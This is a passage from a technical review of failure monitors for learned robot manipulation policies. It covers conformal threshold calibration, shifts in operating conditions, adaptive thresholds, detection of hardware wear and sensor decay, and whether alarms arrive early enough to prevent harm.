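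This does not contradict the bound, which holds only on average over calibrations, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the general result. With n independent calibration runs, coverage is at least as good as a draw from a Beta distribution with mean 1 − α and variance

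α(1 − α) / (n + 2)

For α = 5%, the standard deviation of coverage is 4.8 percentage points with 19 calibration runs and 1.5 with 199. With 199 runs, a tenth of calibrations have coverage below about 93%.

A maker can also choose a threshold that keeps the false alarm rate to at most 5% in nine calibrations out of ten. The largest peak from 45 successful runs meets this standard, since 0.95<sup>45</sup> is just under 0.1. The higher threshold will miss more failures.

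Small choices in the calculation also affect the false alarm rate. Rolland and colleagues leave out the (N + 1) correction and therefore call their error level approximate. With 19 runs, an uncorrected 95th percentile would usually fall close to the second-highest peak, which a new successful run would exceed 10% of the time. Huang and colleagues set a separate 5% threshold for each of two cameras, so if a robot stopped when either camera raised an alarm, its false alarm rate would be guaranteed only to be at most 10%. When they retrained their model with four random seeds, the wrist camera's false alarm rate averaged 4.7%, close to the target.

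All these calculations assume that conditions haven't changed. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that coverage need not follow the Beta distribution after a change. The maker then can't say how bad an unlucky calibration might be.

### Bounding missed failures as well

A bound on missed failures requires examples of failures, and it can fail when those examples leave out conditions the robot later meets. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) tests a warning system calibrated to miss at most 5% of failures. Runs started in either half of a room, and the researchers varied the share that started in the upper half. When the 25 calibration examples came from both halves, the miss rate stayed near 5% as that share changed. When the examples left out the upper half, the miss rate rose with the share of runs that started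 there.

Suppose a threshold is calibrated to miss 5% of failures. If 30% of failures are of a kind absent from the calibration data and the system misses all of them, while still missing 5% of the rest, it misses about 34% of all failures (30% + 0.05 × 70%).

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) bounds both kinds of error. Like *SAFE*, its monitor, VLA-TuG, is a small network that reads a VLA's internal features, but it trains only on the part of each failed run before the mistake becomes apparent. A Gemini model marked that moment on video, and a detection counts as early if the alarm comes no later than the marked moment.

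The researchers set the threshold with a procedure called Learn-then-Test. For each candidate threshold, they count how many successful calibration runs set off an alarm and how many failed runs had no early alarm. They keep the candidate only if each count is so low that it would be very unlikely for a threshold that missed the corresponding target. With 80 successful calibration runs and a target of at most 20% false alarms, their settings allow no more than six alarms, or 7.5%. If no candidate passes, the procedure returns no threshold, so the maker learns before deployment that the detector can't support the requested rates.

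They tested this in simulation on 14 ways of dividing 218 tasks into seen and unseen ones. The table compares it with two common conformal rules at a 20% false alarm target. The peak rule is the one Huang and colleagues use, and the time-varying band is the one from *SAFE*:

| Calibration | Divisions with a threshold | False alarms, seen tasks | False alarms, unseen tasks | Early detections, seen tasks | Early detections, unseen tasks |
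|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn-then-Test | 7 of 14 | 10.4% | 15.5% | 58.1% | 37.0% |
| Peak rule | 14 of 14 | 19.2% | 37.2% | 72.9% | 61.8% |
| Time-varying band | 14 of 14 | 18.0% | 30.7% | 54.4% | 47.0% |

False alarms rose on unseen tasks under all three rules. Learn-then-Test stayed under 20% on average because its strictness had left a wide margin, but that strictness also meant fewer early detections than under the peak rule. The rows cover different divisions because Learn-then-Test returned no threshold in half of them, possibly the harder half.

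According to the paper's summary, the bounds remained valid on unseen tasks in up to 86% of runs, against at most 21% for the baselines. The 86% is six of the seven divisions that had a threshold, at the target where the false alarm bound did best. At other targets the figure fell as low as 40%. The 21% is slightly too low, because one baseline, the time-varying band, reached 29% at one of the same targets. Some of the 14 divisions used the same unseen tasks, and Podolinsky and colleagues describe the percentages as trends, not precise rates.

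With a 15% limit on false alarms, the procedure could certify only that the monitor would catch at least 15% of failures early. With a 50% limit, it could certify at least 65%. On the real robot, each calibration set had only 12 to 14 successes, too few to certify useful targets for both false alarms and early detection.

With both rates bounded, one can also bound the chance that an alarm is genuine. If a share π of runs fail, the false alarm rate is at most α and the detection rate at least β, that chance is at least

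πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

Podolinsky and colleagues report a guarantee of 71% for α = 20% and β = 35%, but more than half of their calibration runs were failures. For a home robot that fails in 5% of attempts, the same bounds guarantee only 8%.

### Calibrating on deliberately altered scenes

A maker who expects dark curtains can hang some during calibration. Rajaprakash and colleagues take this approach with the *SAFE* detector. They change the scene by adding distracting objects or altering the background, reword the instruction, or change both the scene and the instruction, and then run the policy again. They add these altered runs to the ordinary ones used to train the detector, calibrate its threshold, or both. On the real robot, π<sub>0</sub> had 14 successful calibration runs in ordinary scenes and nine in altered ones.

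The test runs included new objects, new tasks, clutter and different lighting. The table gives F1, averaged over tolerated false alarm rates from 10% to 90%:

| Test | *SAFE* | SAFECAST | A monitor that always raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| π<sub>0</sub>, simulated | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π<sub>0</sub>, real | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π<sub>0</sub>-FAST, real | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

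Altered scenes helped in every test. But with π<sub>0</sub> on the real robot, both detectors did worse than a monitor that always raises an alarm, partly because constant alarms still get a high F1 score when most runs fail. The results are also averaged over a wide range of tolerated false-alarm rates, so they don't show whether a threshold set for 10% false alarms produced 10% in the altered scenes.

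Calibrating on a mixture of conditions bounds only the average rate across the mixture. If half the calibration runs have a dark curtain, an overall rate of 5% could mean 1% without the curtain and 9% with it. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee, and that it may do worse on changes unlike the ones they staged.

Still, a maker who calibrates with dark curtains has also tested the robot with them, and so has evidence about how it performs there before raising the threshold. Raising the threshold would be a mistake for conditions in which the robot rarely succeeds.

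### Thresholds that move during operation

No maker can stage every change in advance. Ward and colleagues expect changing surroundings, hardware wear and sensor drift to undermine their own guarantee, and they suggest adaptive calibration or refitting for long deployments. The best-known way to adapt a threshold is adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021. Applied to false alarms, it replaces the fixed level α with a working level α<sub>t</sub> and updates it after each successful run:

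α<sub>t+1</sub> = α<sub>t</sub> + λ(α − err<sub>t</sub>)

Here err<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the run set off a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and λ controls the speed of adaptation. The next threshold is the level that a share 1 − α<sub>t</sub> of past peaks stay under. After T runs, the observed false alarm rate differs from α by at most

(max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (Tλ)

This holds for any sequence of data, exchangeable or not. With α and λ both 5%, the difference is at most 20/T, so 400 runs are enough to bring it within five percentage points.

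The rule achieves this partly by turning the monitor off. Starting from α<sub>t</sub> = 0.05, one false alarm lowers the level to 0.0025, and a second lowers it to −0.045. When the level is zero or below, the threshold is infinite. Each successful run without an alarm adds 0.0025, so the monitor can't raise an alarm until 19 more runs have succeeded, and it misses any failure in the meantime.

Worsening conditions can go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose mugs begin to slip in the gripper in a new home, but the robot usually recovers. The slips raise the scores, alarms on successful runs count as false, and the threshold rises until slips no longer trigger an alarm. Gradual ageing can have the same effect.

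The rule also needs to know how each run would have ended, which nobody learns if the robot stops at every alarm. Someone must let some flagged runs continue or judge them afterwards, and this happens only occasionally. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends online calibration to such occasional labels. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a monitor that adjusts its threshold and refits the last layer of its detector after each run, using only whether the run succeeded. It can therefore learn from failures it missed, but only after they happen.

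Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, adjust the robot's behaviour directly. A number λ<sub>t</sub> now sets how boldly the robot acts, and after each decision the system observes a loss ℓ<sub>t</sub> between 0 and 1:

λ<sub>t+1</sub> = λ<sub>t</sub> + η(ε − ℓ<sub>t</sub>)

The average loss then approaches the target ε or less, provided that some cautious setting keeps the loss low within a fixed number of steps. This assumption is reasonable for a robot that can stop among pedestrians, but there may be no safe setting once a glass is slipping from the gripper.

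A guarantee on average loss also allows rare disasters. With ε = 5%, 19 harmless steps offset one step with the maximum loss. In a simulation with pedestrians recorded in a drone video, Lekeufack and colleagues set a target distance of 2 m from the nearest person. With slow adaptation, the robot's distance averaged 3.3 m, but it still collided with someone. Faster adaptation avoided collisions, but the test used only one video and one starting point.

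*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) proposes an adaptive filter that gets feedback without human labels by comparing the state a world model predicted with the state inferred from the next camera images. Adaptive conformal inference turns recent errors into a radius, and the filter assumes the worst state within that radius of the next prediction. If that state looks unsafe, a backup controller takes over. Larger errors therefore make the robot more cautious, whereas an adaptive alarm threshold becomes more permissive after repeated false alarms.

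In one simulation, a car entered a slippery patch that raised its speed by half. The ensemble disagreement that UNISafe relies on stayed low because the networks made similar errors, but the prediction error rose sharply and the new filter steered the car away in time. The researchers also made 480 runs on a real robot arm, replaying recorded attempts to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the world model received delayed images, the new filter rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best competing method.

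The formal result is much weaker than the results of these experiments. Cao and Bansal cap the radius so that the filter doesn't consider absurd states, and they set the cap from calibration runs, which restores exchangeability. With their hardware settings, the theorem gives at least a 75% probability that errors exceed the radius in at most 45% of steps, plus a term that shrinks over time. They say the method provides no formal safety guarantee.

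### A test in new buildings

Experiments on changed conditions mostly use new tasks in a familiar simulator or altered scenes in one laboratory. A more decisive test would fix the score, the threshold and the rule for updating it, then run the robot in homes that supplied no data. The robot would record alarms without acting on them, with a person ready to intervene, so that most flagged runs could finish. For each home, the researchers would report how many successes the monitor flagged and how many failures it missed. They would also state in advance whether the home met the validated conditions, since an alarm on a successful run may be correct in a home that did not.

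The number of homes matters more than the number of runs, because runs in one kitchen share its light, floor and furniture. If the false alarm rate stayed within the limit in all of 20 randomly chosen homes, researchers could be 95% confident only that it would do so in at least 86% of similar homes (0.86<sup>20</sup> is about 0.05). As with the kettle trips, a claim about 95% of homes would take 59 homes without an exception. No published robot study appears to have run this test in even 20 homes.

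## Can monitors notice slow wear and sensor decay?

A robot that stays in one kitchen can still leave its validated conditions, because its own parts change. Gears loosen, gripper pads wear smooth and grease clouds the camera lens. Each run differs only slightly from the one before, so the monitor's score may not cross its threshold on any run. Frequent recalibration may also add the fault to the monitor's baseline for normal operation.

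Suppose wear raises the normally distributed peak scores from the earlier curtain example by a tenth of a standard deviation each week. If the maker resets the threshold every week from the previous week's runs, about 6% of successful runs set off an alarm instead of the intended 5%, and that rate stays the same as wear continues. Keeping the first week's threshold would instead let the rate reach 64% after 20 weeks. The online rule that raises a threshold after false alarms adjusts to wear in much the same way.

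### What each fault does to a policy

**Camera alignment.** If a camera tilts by 2°, an object 1 m away seems to move by about 3.5 cm. *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains that a VLA trained with its camera and base in one position memorises the relation between them. The robot's own sensors don't detect a shifted base, because their pose readings stay the same.

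The harm from camera errors depends on the policy. Some policies receive the camera's position as an input, and small errors in it may matter little. In simulation, *VersaCamVLA* (2026) found that errors of about 20 mm and 2° lowered average success only from 52.6% to 52.1%. *GeoProp* (2026) still outperformed two competing methods with errors of up to 2.5 cm and 1.5°, though errors in depth, pitch and yaw reduced its performance more than errors in roll. On a real robot, *Spatially Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports no noticeable loss when vibration shifted the camera slightly. A hard knock is different because it changes the image itself, and the camera bump in the FAIL-Detect simulations lowered success on all four tasks.

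As grease and scratches build up on a camera lens, they soften edges and lower contrast, so the policy receives slightly worse images each week. A novelty score may respond weakly, as one did to blurred images in the runway experiment.

**Encoder offset.** An encoder measures the angle of a joint. If its zero point slips by 1° at the shoulder of a 60 cm arm, the gripper is about 1 cm from its calculated position. A monitor that compares commanded with measured motion misses this, because a commanded turn of 10° still reads as 10°. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (2026) warns that estimates sharing a bad calibration can agree and all be wrong. A camera pointed at the gripper gives an independent measurement of its position.

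Joint friction is highest near zero speed, so it mostly spoils small, slow corrections, such as the last centimetre before a grasp. Backlash is play between gear teeth, and it grows with wear. When a joint reverses, its motor has to turn through the gap before the arm moves. If the gap is half a degree, a gripper at the end of a 60 cm arm lags by about 5 mm. An encoder on the motor's side of the gears doesn't register this lag.

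Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors*, simulated aged joints. The VLA π<sub>0.5</sub> succeeded in 97% of attempts with a healthy arm, 33% with extra friction and backlash in every joint, and 56% when only the elbow had aged. The researchers chose the severity, so these figures don't show how quickly real arms decline. The effect also depends on which joint is weak. *Health-Conditioned Vision-Language-Action Models for Malfunction-Aware Robot Control* (2026), also using simulation, found that a mild weakness in the shoulder cut success from 97.5% to 45%, while even a severe weakness in a joint beyond the elbow did not lower it. A monitor that predicts task failure could therefore give no warning about a failing joint until the owner asks for a task that needs it.

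Two gripper fingers holding a 0.4 kg mug must each squeeze with about 2.5 newtons if the coefficient of friction is 0.8, and with about 4.9 newtons if pad wear has halved that coefficient. A policy that learned to squeeze with 4 newtons will start dropping mugs, although the camera image and joint readings look normal until the mug slips.

### A frozen reference and a fixed self-test

To counter thresholds that creep, the maker can record scores while the robot is in good condition and keep them as a permanent reference. The continuous measure of mismatch that Munn and colleagues propose could work this way if the first calibration run stayed in use. But new curtains and different chores also change the scores, and a software update can make the old reference useless. The maker then has to record a new one, and someone should inspect the robot first so that the new reference doesn't include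 wear that has built up.

A fixed self-test removes most of these influences. It extends the morning camera check suggested earlier to the rest of the robot, which makes the same scripted movements each day without the learned policy. The checks below follow from how each fault works, and nobody appears to have tested them as a set on a learned robot:

| Fault | Self-test | Reading to compare | What could mislead it |
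|---|---|---|---|
| Camera out of alignment | Look at a mark on the robot's base | Position of the mark in the picture | Someone has moved the mark |
| Dirty or ageing lens | Photograph the same mark under the robot's own lamp | Sharpness and contrast | Dirt on another part of the lens |
| Encoder offset | Move each joint gently to a fixed stop | Angle at contact | A bent or worn stop |
| Friction | Sweep each joint slowly | Motor current | Temperature |
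| Backlash | Reverse each joint by a small amount | Motor turn before the camera records movement | A camera too coarse to resolve it |
| Worn pads | Grip a test bar with a set force and pull | Pull at which the bar slips | Grease on the bar |

Heat can be mistaken for wear because both degrade performance. Sagar and Senanayake (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation*, ran a lifting policy on one small physical arm, with 20 trials per condition. It succeeded in all 20 when the arm was cool, 15 when the shoulder was above 50°C, and 14 when the wrist was hot too. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a system that tests policies on real arms around the clock. Its scores stayed consistent for eight hours, then drifted as the motors overheated, so its operators now pause it for 20 minutes every six hours. Motors cool overnight but worn gears don't recover, so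 testing the cold arm each morning separates wear from heat.

### Adding up small deviations

A daily reading may still vary too much for one morning's value to reveal slow wear. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test adds up deviations that are each too small to justify an alarm. If x<sub>n</sub> is the reading on morning n, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the frozen reference, the test computes

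z<sub>n</sub> = (x<sub>n</sub> − μ) / σ, and S<sub>n</sub> = max(0, S<sub>n−1</sub> + z<sub>n</sub> − k)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. The allowance k lets ordinary variation drain away, and the floor at zero stops a long healthy period from hiding later wear. Common settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5.

Say the home robot reaches for the mark on its base every morning while the camera measures how far it misses. The healthy average is 2.0 mm, with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm. A gear then wears, and the average rises to about 2.5 mm:

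| Morning | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss (mm) | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| z | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| S | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.5 |

The alarm comes on the ninth morning, although no single reading was remarkable. If healthy readings are independent and normally distributed, this test raises a false alarm about once in 940 mornings. A threshold on single readings with the same false alarm rate would sit at about 3.5 mm. The average delays are:

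| Rise in the average miss | Cumulative sum | Single-reading threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 mm | 38 mornings | about 200 mornings |
| 0.5 mm | 10 mornings | 52 mornings |
| 1.5 mm | 3 mornings | 2 mornings |

The cumulative sum detects small shifts much faster but has no advantage for a sudden knock, so a maker would want both methods. It is also sensitive to errors in the reference. A reference mean estimated from 30 healthy mornings is typically off by about 0.09 mm. If it is too low by that much, false alarms come about once in 225 mornings.

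Ward and colleagues argue that control charts such as CUSUM suit robots poorly because they assume stable conditions and independent noise. This is a good objection to charting raw joint readings during a task. It is weaker when the chart tracks one number a day from a fixed movement, although damp weather or a loose carpet could still shift the readings for days.

A martingale test doesn't assume that readings follow a normal distribution. It keeps a score that starts at 1. Each morning, the score is multiplied by 1.5 if the new reading falls in the upper half of the earlier readings and by 0.5 if it falls in the lower half. On a healthy robot both are equally likely, so the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. With the 0.5 mm rise, a reading lands above the healthy median 84% of the time, and the score reaches 20 after about 13 mornings.

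That figure assumes that wear starts on the first day. After 100 healthy mornings, the stake has typically shrunk below a millionth, and recovery would take about 75 mornings. Resetting the stake to 1 whenever it falls lower solves this, but a limit of 20 then guarantees only that false alarms come at least 20 mornings apart on average. Guaranteeing 940 mornings requires a limit of 940, and detection then takes about 30 mornings with this simple bet. The guarantee also requires comparing each reading with all earlier ones, including those taken after the wear began, which slows the test further. A frozen reference makes the test faster, but the guarantee is then only approximate.

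### Evidence from physical robots

Lee and colleagues ran the same VLAs on two physical arms of one make, one new and one used for a year. The normalised gap between commanded and executed motion averaged 32.9% on the new arm and 35.0% on the old one. A fleet-wide threshold could not rely on a difference that small, since two new arms might differ by as much. The policies also did about equally well on both arms, with 43% success on each for π<sub>0.5</sub>. But the researchers had trained the policies on recordings from each arm, so the training may have compensated for some of the wear. One pair of arms is too little evidence to generalise about wear, but the result suggests comparing each robot with its own past.

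Sagar and Senanayake report that OpenVLA-OFT's developers saw a sharp fall in a two-armed robot's success between training and a second test weeks later. The robot was running their learned policy, a modified OpenVLA. They blamed wear in a few joints, but that explanation does not come from a controlled comparison.

The longest record comes from robot football, where humanoids stand up using error-compensating position control. *Stand Up, NAO!* (2025) covers many robots in different states of wear. In 2019 the teams had a newly released model with little joint play, and the team B-Human failed only two attempts to stand. By 2024 success rates had fallen sharply for both B-Human and a team using B-Human's 2021 code. Competition results alone can't show how much of this decline came from worn joints, because carpets and software can also change between years.

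Success rates are an insensitive measure of mechanical condition. In *Practice Is Not Free* (2026), a small hardware study with two conditions, the researchers re-seated a robot's wrist link after the first two of five sessions. In one condition, success was 81% before the repair and 75% and 80% after it. In the other, it was 71% before and 60% after. Nobody could have inferred the repair from these figures.

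### When the policy adapts to the wear

Lee and colleagues built a policy that compensates for wear. After each action chunk, their method subtracts the measured error from the command and trains the policy towards the corrected command. Average success for π<sub>0.5</sub> rose from 43% to 76% on the new arm and from 43% to 74% on the old one, over 100 attempts each. These gains are large, and few owners would give them up to make monitoring easier.

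Suppose friction makes the arm move 9 cm when the policy commands 10 cm. A policy that adapts to the friction commands about 11 cm, and the arm moves 10 cm. The arm's path, the camera image and the success rate all return to normal, so monitors that rely on them can no longer detect the friction. A monitor that compares commands with motion still measures a gap of about 1 cm, unless its world model keeps training on recent runs and learns to predict the gap. Adaptation also changes the policy's network, which may shift the internal features that some monitors compare with a stored reference.

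Adaptation can compensate for wear only up to a point. In the simulation with weakened joints, an adaptive policy succeeded in 99% of attempts with a healthy arm, but when the shoulder or elbow was at its weakest, success on some tasks stayed at 0% with or without adaptation. A home robot that adapts may work normally for months and then decline quickly. *Physical AI* warns that retraining on every deviation can teach a model to compensate for a deteriorating machine, and says that a loose camera mount calls for repair and recalibration.

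The size of the correction can indicate wear. A maker could record how far the adapted command differs from the original policy's command on a fixed set of images, run a cumulative sum on the difference, and have the robot request service when the sum reaches a set limit. Some designs make wear easier to track by keeping the hardware's condition separate from the policy. Sagar and Senanayake's method adjusts commands only when joint temperature, current or voltage leaves its normal band, so a log of its adjustments would show when the motors were under stress. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) gives the policy an estimate of each joint's health as an input. In simulation, such policies did better than policies trained with the same degraded joints but without the estimate, so an explicit estimate can help control as well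 as maintenance. The scripted self-test also keeps working, because it bypasses the adapted policy.

### The missing service records

No published study appears to have followed learned robots in service for months while recording a monitor's scores, measured wear and repairs. The longest continuous run in *AutoEval* lasted 24 hours and included about 850 attempts. The system repeats any attempt in which a motor fails and leaves the failed one out of its scores. This makes sense for comparing policies but discards evidence that a study of wear would need. *Practice Is Not Free* uses joint travel as a stand-in for actuator wear but has not yet related it to motor current or temperature.

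Fleet data could fill part of the gap if makers sort it by robot and hardware version. *Physical AI* notes that an improved fleet average can hide a decline on one version of a gripper. Comparing each robot with similar robots on the same day would remove the effect of a software update that affects them all, but it would also hide wear that progresses equally in all of them.

A manufacturer can already partly test whether a monitor notices wear and sensor decay by fitting pads and gears from old robots to a new one, tilting its camera by known angles, and counting the days until the monitor raises an alarm. These tests introduce each fault at full size in a single day, so they don't show whether the monitor would still raise an alarm if the same faults developed gradually over a year while the curtains, software and chores also changed.

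## Do alarms come early enough to prevent harm?

A worn gear gives a monitor weeks to raise an alarm, whereas a glass slipping out of the gripper gives it about a tenth of a second. An alarm prevents harm only if the robot reaches a safe state within the time-to-harm, which runs from the first sign of trouble to the point after which nothing can prevent the damage. Researchers have rarely measured this time, so the table gives rough calculations for a home robot:

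| Harm | Assumptions | Time-to-harm |
|---|---|---|
| A glass slips out of the gripper | The pads cover 3 cm of the glass, and friction carries half its weight | 0.1 s |
| The arm pinches a hand against the worktop | The arm closes a 10 cm gap at 25 cm per second | 0.4 s |
| Hot coffee spills | A mug 8 cm wide, filled to 1 cm below the rim, tips at 30° per second | 0.5 s |
| A two-legged robot falls | Its centre of mass is 0.7 m up, and a lean of 2° grows to 20° | 0.8 s |

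The glass takes another 0.4 seconds to fall from a 90 cm worktop to the floor, but stopping the arm during that time does not save it.

### From the first sign to a safe state

Between the first sign of trouble and a safe state, the camera has to take a picture that shows the trouble, the monitor has to compute its score, the score usually has to stay high for a while, the software has to choose a response, and the robot has to carry it out. Suppose the home robot's camera takes ten pictures a second, computing the score takes 0.04 seconds, the monitor waits for three high scores in a row, and the arm needs 0.3 seconds to brake. Even if choosing the response takes no time, the delays can add up to 0.1 + 0.04 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.64 seconds. That is too slow for the glass, the hand and the coffee. It is fast enough for the fall, but braking would not prevent the fall.

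Monitors often wait for several high scores to avoid false alarms. The monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) raises an alarm only after its score exceeds the threshold for a fixed number of consecutive frames, so a single noisy frame cannot trigger it. Seligmann and colleagues instead smooth their plan-disagreement score, and needed strong smoothing for good detection rates. Suppose the disagreement jumps from zero to twice the threshold and stays there. The smoothed score moves a tenth of the way to the new value at each update, so it crosses the threshold at the seventh update (1 − 0.9<sup>7</sup> = 0.52). If the policy replans every 0.4 seconds, the alarm comes 2.4 to 2.8 seconds after the trouble starts, although the monitor's computation takes only 1 to 3 milliseconds. Their feature distance needs no smoothing, which helps explain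 why it tends to raise alarms earlier.

A monitor that uses a longer history reacts more slowly. When Huang and colleagues lengthened the image history of their surgical monitor from one step to eight, its average delay on the same 145 failures rose from 0.63 to 0.84 seconds.

### The clearance a slow monitor needs

Safety engineers convert response time into distance. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the third edition of the standard ISO 13855, covers how far a safeguard such as a light curtain must stand from a machine, so that the machine stops before a person reaches it. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the current formula:

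S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z

S is the separation distance, which must be at least 100 mm. K is the person's approach speed, 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 for a reaching arm. T is the time from when the safeguard reacts until the machine is safe. D<sub>DS</sub> is how far a hand can get past the safeguard before it reacts, and Z covers supplementary allowances.

In the FAIL-Detect experiments, the temporal consistency score took 1.45 seconds per decision and logpZO took about 0.04. For a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the slower score adds 2.3 m to the separation distance and the faster one adds 6 cm. Braking for 0.3 seconds adds 0.48 m in both cases. A robot that relied on the slower score would have to start braking when a person was still 2.8 m away, so in many kitchens it would have to stop whenever anyone came in. If the robot also drove towards the person at 0.5 m/s, the slower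 score alone would require 3 m of separation.

Published timings are hard to use in this distance formula because ISO defines a device's response time as the maximum, while papers mostly report averages. Huang and colleagues measured delays with a mean of 0.98 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.71 seconds, so a distance based on the mean would often be too short.

The standard also leaves out every harm in the table except the pinched hand. It applies to people aged 14 and over who walk or reach towards the machine, and it does not consider running, jumping or falling. It excludes heat, ejected fluids and objects that fall under gravity. For the pinched hand, its calculation assumes that the safeguard reacts to the person, but a score that measures the policy's plans may not change when somebody approaches. A laser scanner is a better trigger for that hazard.

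### What published detection times hide

Most papers give detection time as a fraction of the rollout. A three-second delay is 30% of a ten-second task but only 1% of a five-minute one, so a late alarm can look fast in a long task. Averages that leave out missed failures also make a monitor that catches only obvious failures look better than it is.

Seligmann and colleagues propose a measure, AUCPDT, that combines accuracy and speed. They define a penalized detection time for each failed run, which counts a missed failure as 1, as *SAFE* does. At each possible threshold, they average this time over all failures and plot it against precision (the share of alarms that are correct). AUCPDT is the area under the curve, and lower values are better.

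AUCPDT shows differences that accuracy alone misses. With the smaller VLA in simulation, temporal consistency was more accurate than feature distance, but feature distance combined precision and early warning better, with an AUCPDT of 0.20 against 0.31 (lower is better).

Römer and colleagues use timestep-wise accuracy for a similar purpose. In their tests, it was higher when FIPER required both of its scores to exceed their thresholds than when it required only one, although requiring only one raises alarms earlier. A metric that combines delay and false alarms sets a fixed trade-off between them, but the right trade-off depends on the hazard.

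Suppose the home robot carries a mug for 60 seconds. The mug starts to tip after 30 seconds and the coffee spills half a second later, so with 0.3 seconds of braking an alarm has to come by 30.2 seconds. Three monitors with equal precision watch the run:

| Monitor | First alarm | Penalized detection time | Coffee saved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30.1 s, as the mug tips | 0.502 | Yes |
| B | 31.5 s, after the spill | 0.525 | No |
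| C | 6 s, because of a shadow | 0.100 | Only by accident |

A and B get nearly the same result, although only A prevents the spill. C gets by far the best result, even though its alarm had nothing to do with the mug, because any alarm in a failed run counts as correct. Seligmann and colleagues count a missed failure as 1 because they assume that the time limit would reveal it anyway. This is reasonable when a failure only wastes time, but not when it can scald somebody.

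Marking the moment of failure by hand takes a lot of work, and the choice is arbitrary when a policy may retry. If a robot misses a grasp twice and then runs out of time, annotators could defend several different moments. The choice is less arbitrary for the failures that matter most here, because the moment of an injury or a broken glass is much clearer. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* uses an automatic rule instead, under which failure starts when the robot drops the object for the last time or falls too far behind the usual pace of successful runs, whichever comes first.

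### Detecting a failure and predicting one

A monitor that detects a failure raises its alarm once the mistake has happened, and a monitor that predicts one raises it beforehand. Papers use the two words loosely, and their rules for counting alarms differ accordingly:

| Work | Alarm half a second before the marked failure | Alarm half a second after it |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Reported separately, not as a detection | Counts as a detection |
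| Podolinsky and colleagues | Counts as an early detection | Does not count as early |
| Seligmann and colleagues | Counts | Counts, with a slightly worse time |

Huang and colleagues measured the delay from the marked start of a failure to the alarm, including computation time. Their simulator ran at about a fifth of real speed, so the delays on real surgical tasks are the better guide. These averaged 0.07 seconds when the instrument lost its grip on the tissue, 0.25 seconds when the arm drifted sideways, 1.58 seconds when the tube was misaligned, and 1.70 seconds when the camera image froze. The averages include only failures that the monitor caught. A simple program that compares successive images should detect a frozen camera much sooner, and the researchers agree that dedicated checks may be enough for such faults.

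Vision-language models are much slower. Huang and colleagues gave one of them a single video frame per second, so up to a second could pass before it received an image of the failure. Using the wrist camera, it detected 18% of failures and raised false alarms in 16% of successful runs. The hazard monitor in *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) took 6 to 51 seconds to display a warning, averaging 20 seconds over 88 samples. At the longer delays, warnings typically came after the robot had acted. Even so, 73% of people surveyed agreed that the monitor helped them feel safer, so late warnings may give people unwarranted confidence.

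To test whether alarms came before failures, Podolinsky and colleagues compared each alarm with the marked moment of the mistake or, if there was no clear mistake, the moment when a human operator would have taken over. They plotted the share of failures flagged by that moment against the false alarm rate, up to 40%, and scaled the area under the curve from 0 to 100. Random alarms would score at most about 20. On the real robot, their monitor scored 47.6 on tasks it had trained on and 25.8 on a new task, which is only slightly better than chance. *SAFE* scored 44.5 and 25.1. The score does not show how early alarms came, because an alarm one millisecond before the marked moment counts as much as one five seconds before.

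Park and colleagues reported an average lead of 2% of a rollout. In a 30-second task, that would be 0.6 seconds, about twice the time the home robot's arm needs to brake. But many alarms may have had shorter leads than the average.

### The last moment at which a stop still helps

One study, *PREFAIL* (Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues, 2026), measured the last moment at which an emergency stop can still prevent a failure. An industrial arm carries an object on a flat tray at its maximum joint speed, and the run fails if the object falls off. Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues replay a failed run and trigger the stop at different times, halving the remaining interval after each attempt. They did this physically on the real arm. If a run fails after 0.86 seconds and the camera records 30 frames a second, about five replays are enough to find the deadline to within one frame.

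The monitor tracks how the object moves relative to the tray and outputs a risk between 0 and 1, trained to reach 0.5 at the deadline. An alarm after the deadline counts as a false alarm, even though the object does fall. On 254 real runs with boxes, 94% of the alarms from the best version were correct and in time. The FAIL-Detect scores flagged every run, successful or not. The comparison is uneven because the new monitor was trained on failures from this task with the deadlines marked, while the FAIL-Detect scores use no recorded failures.

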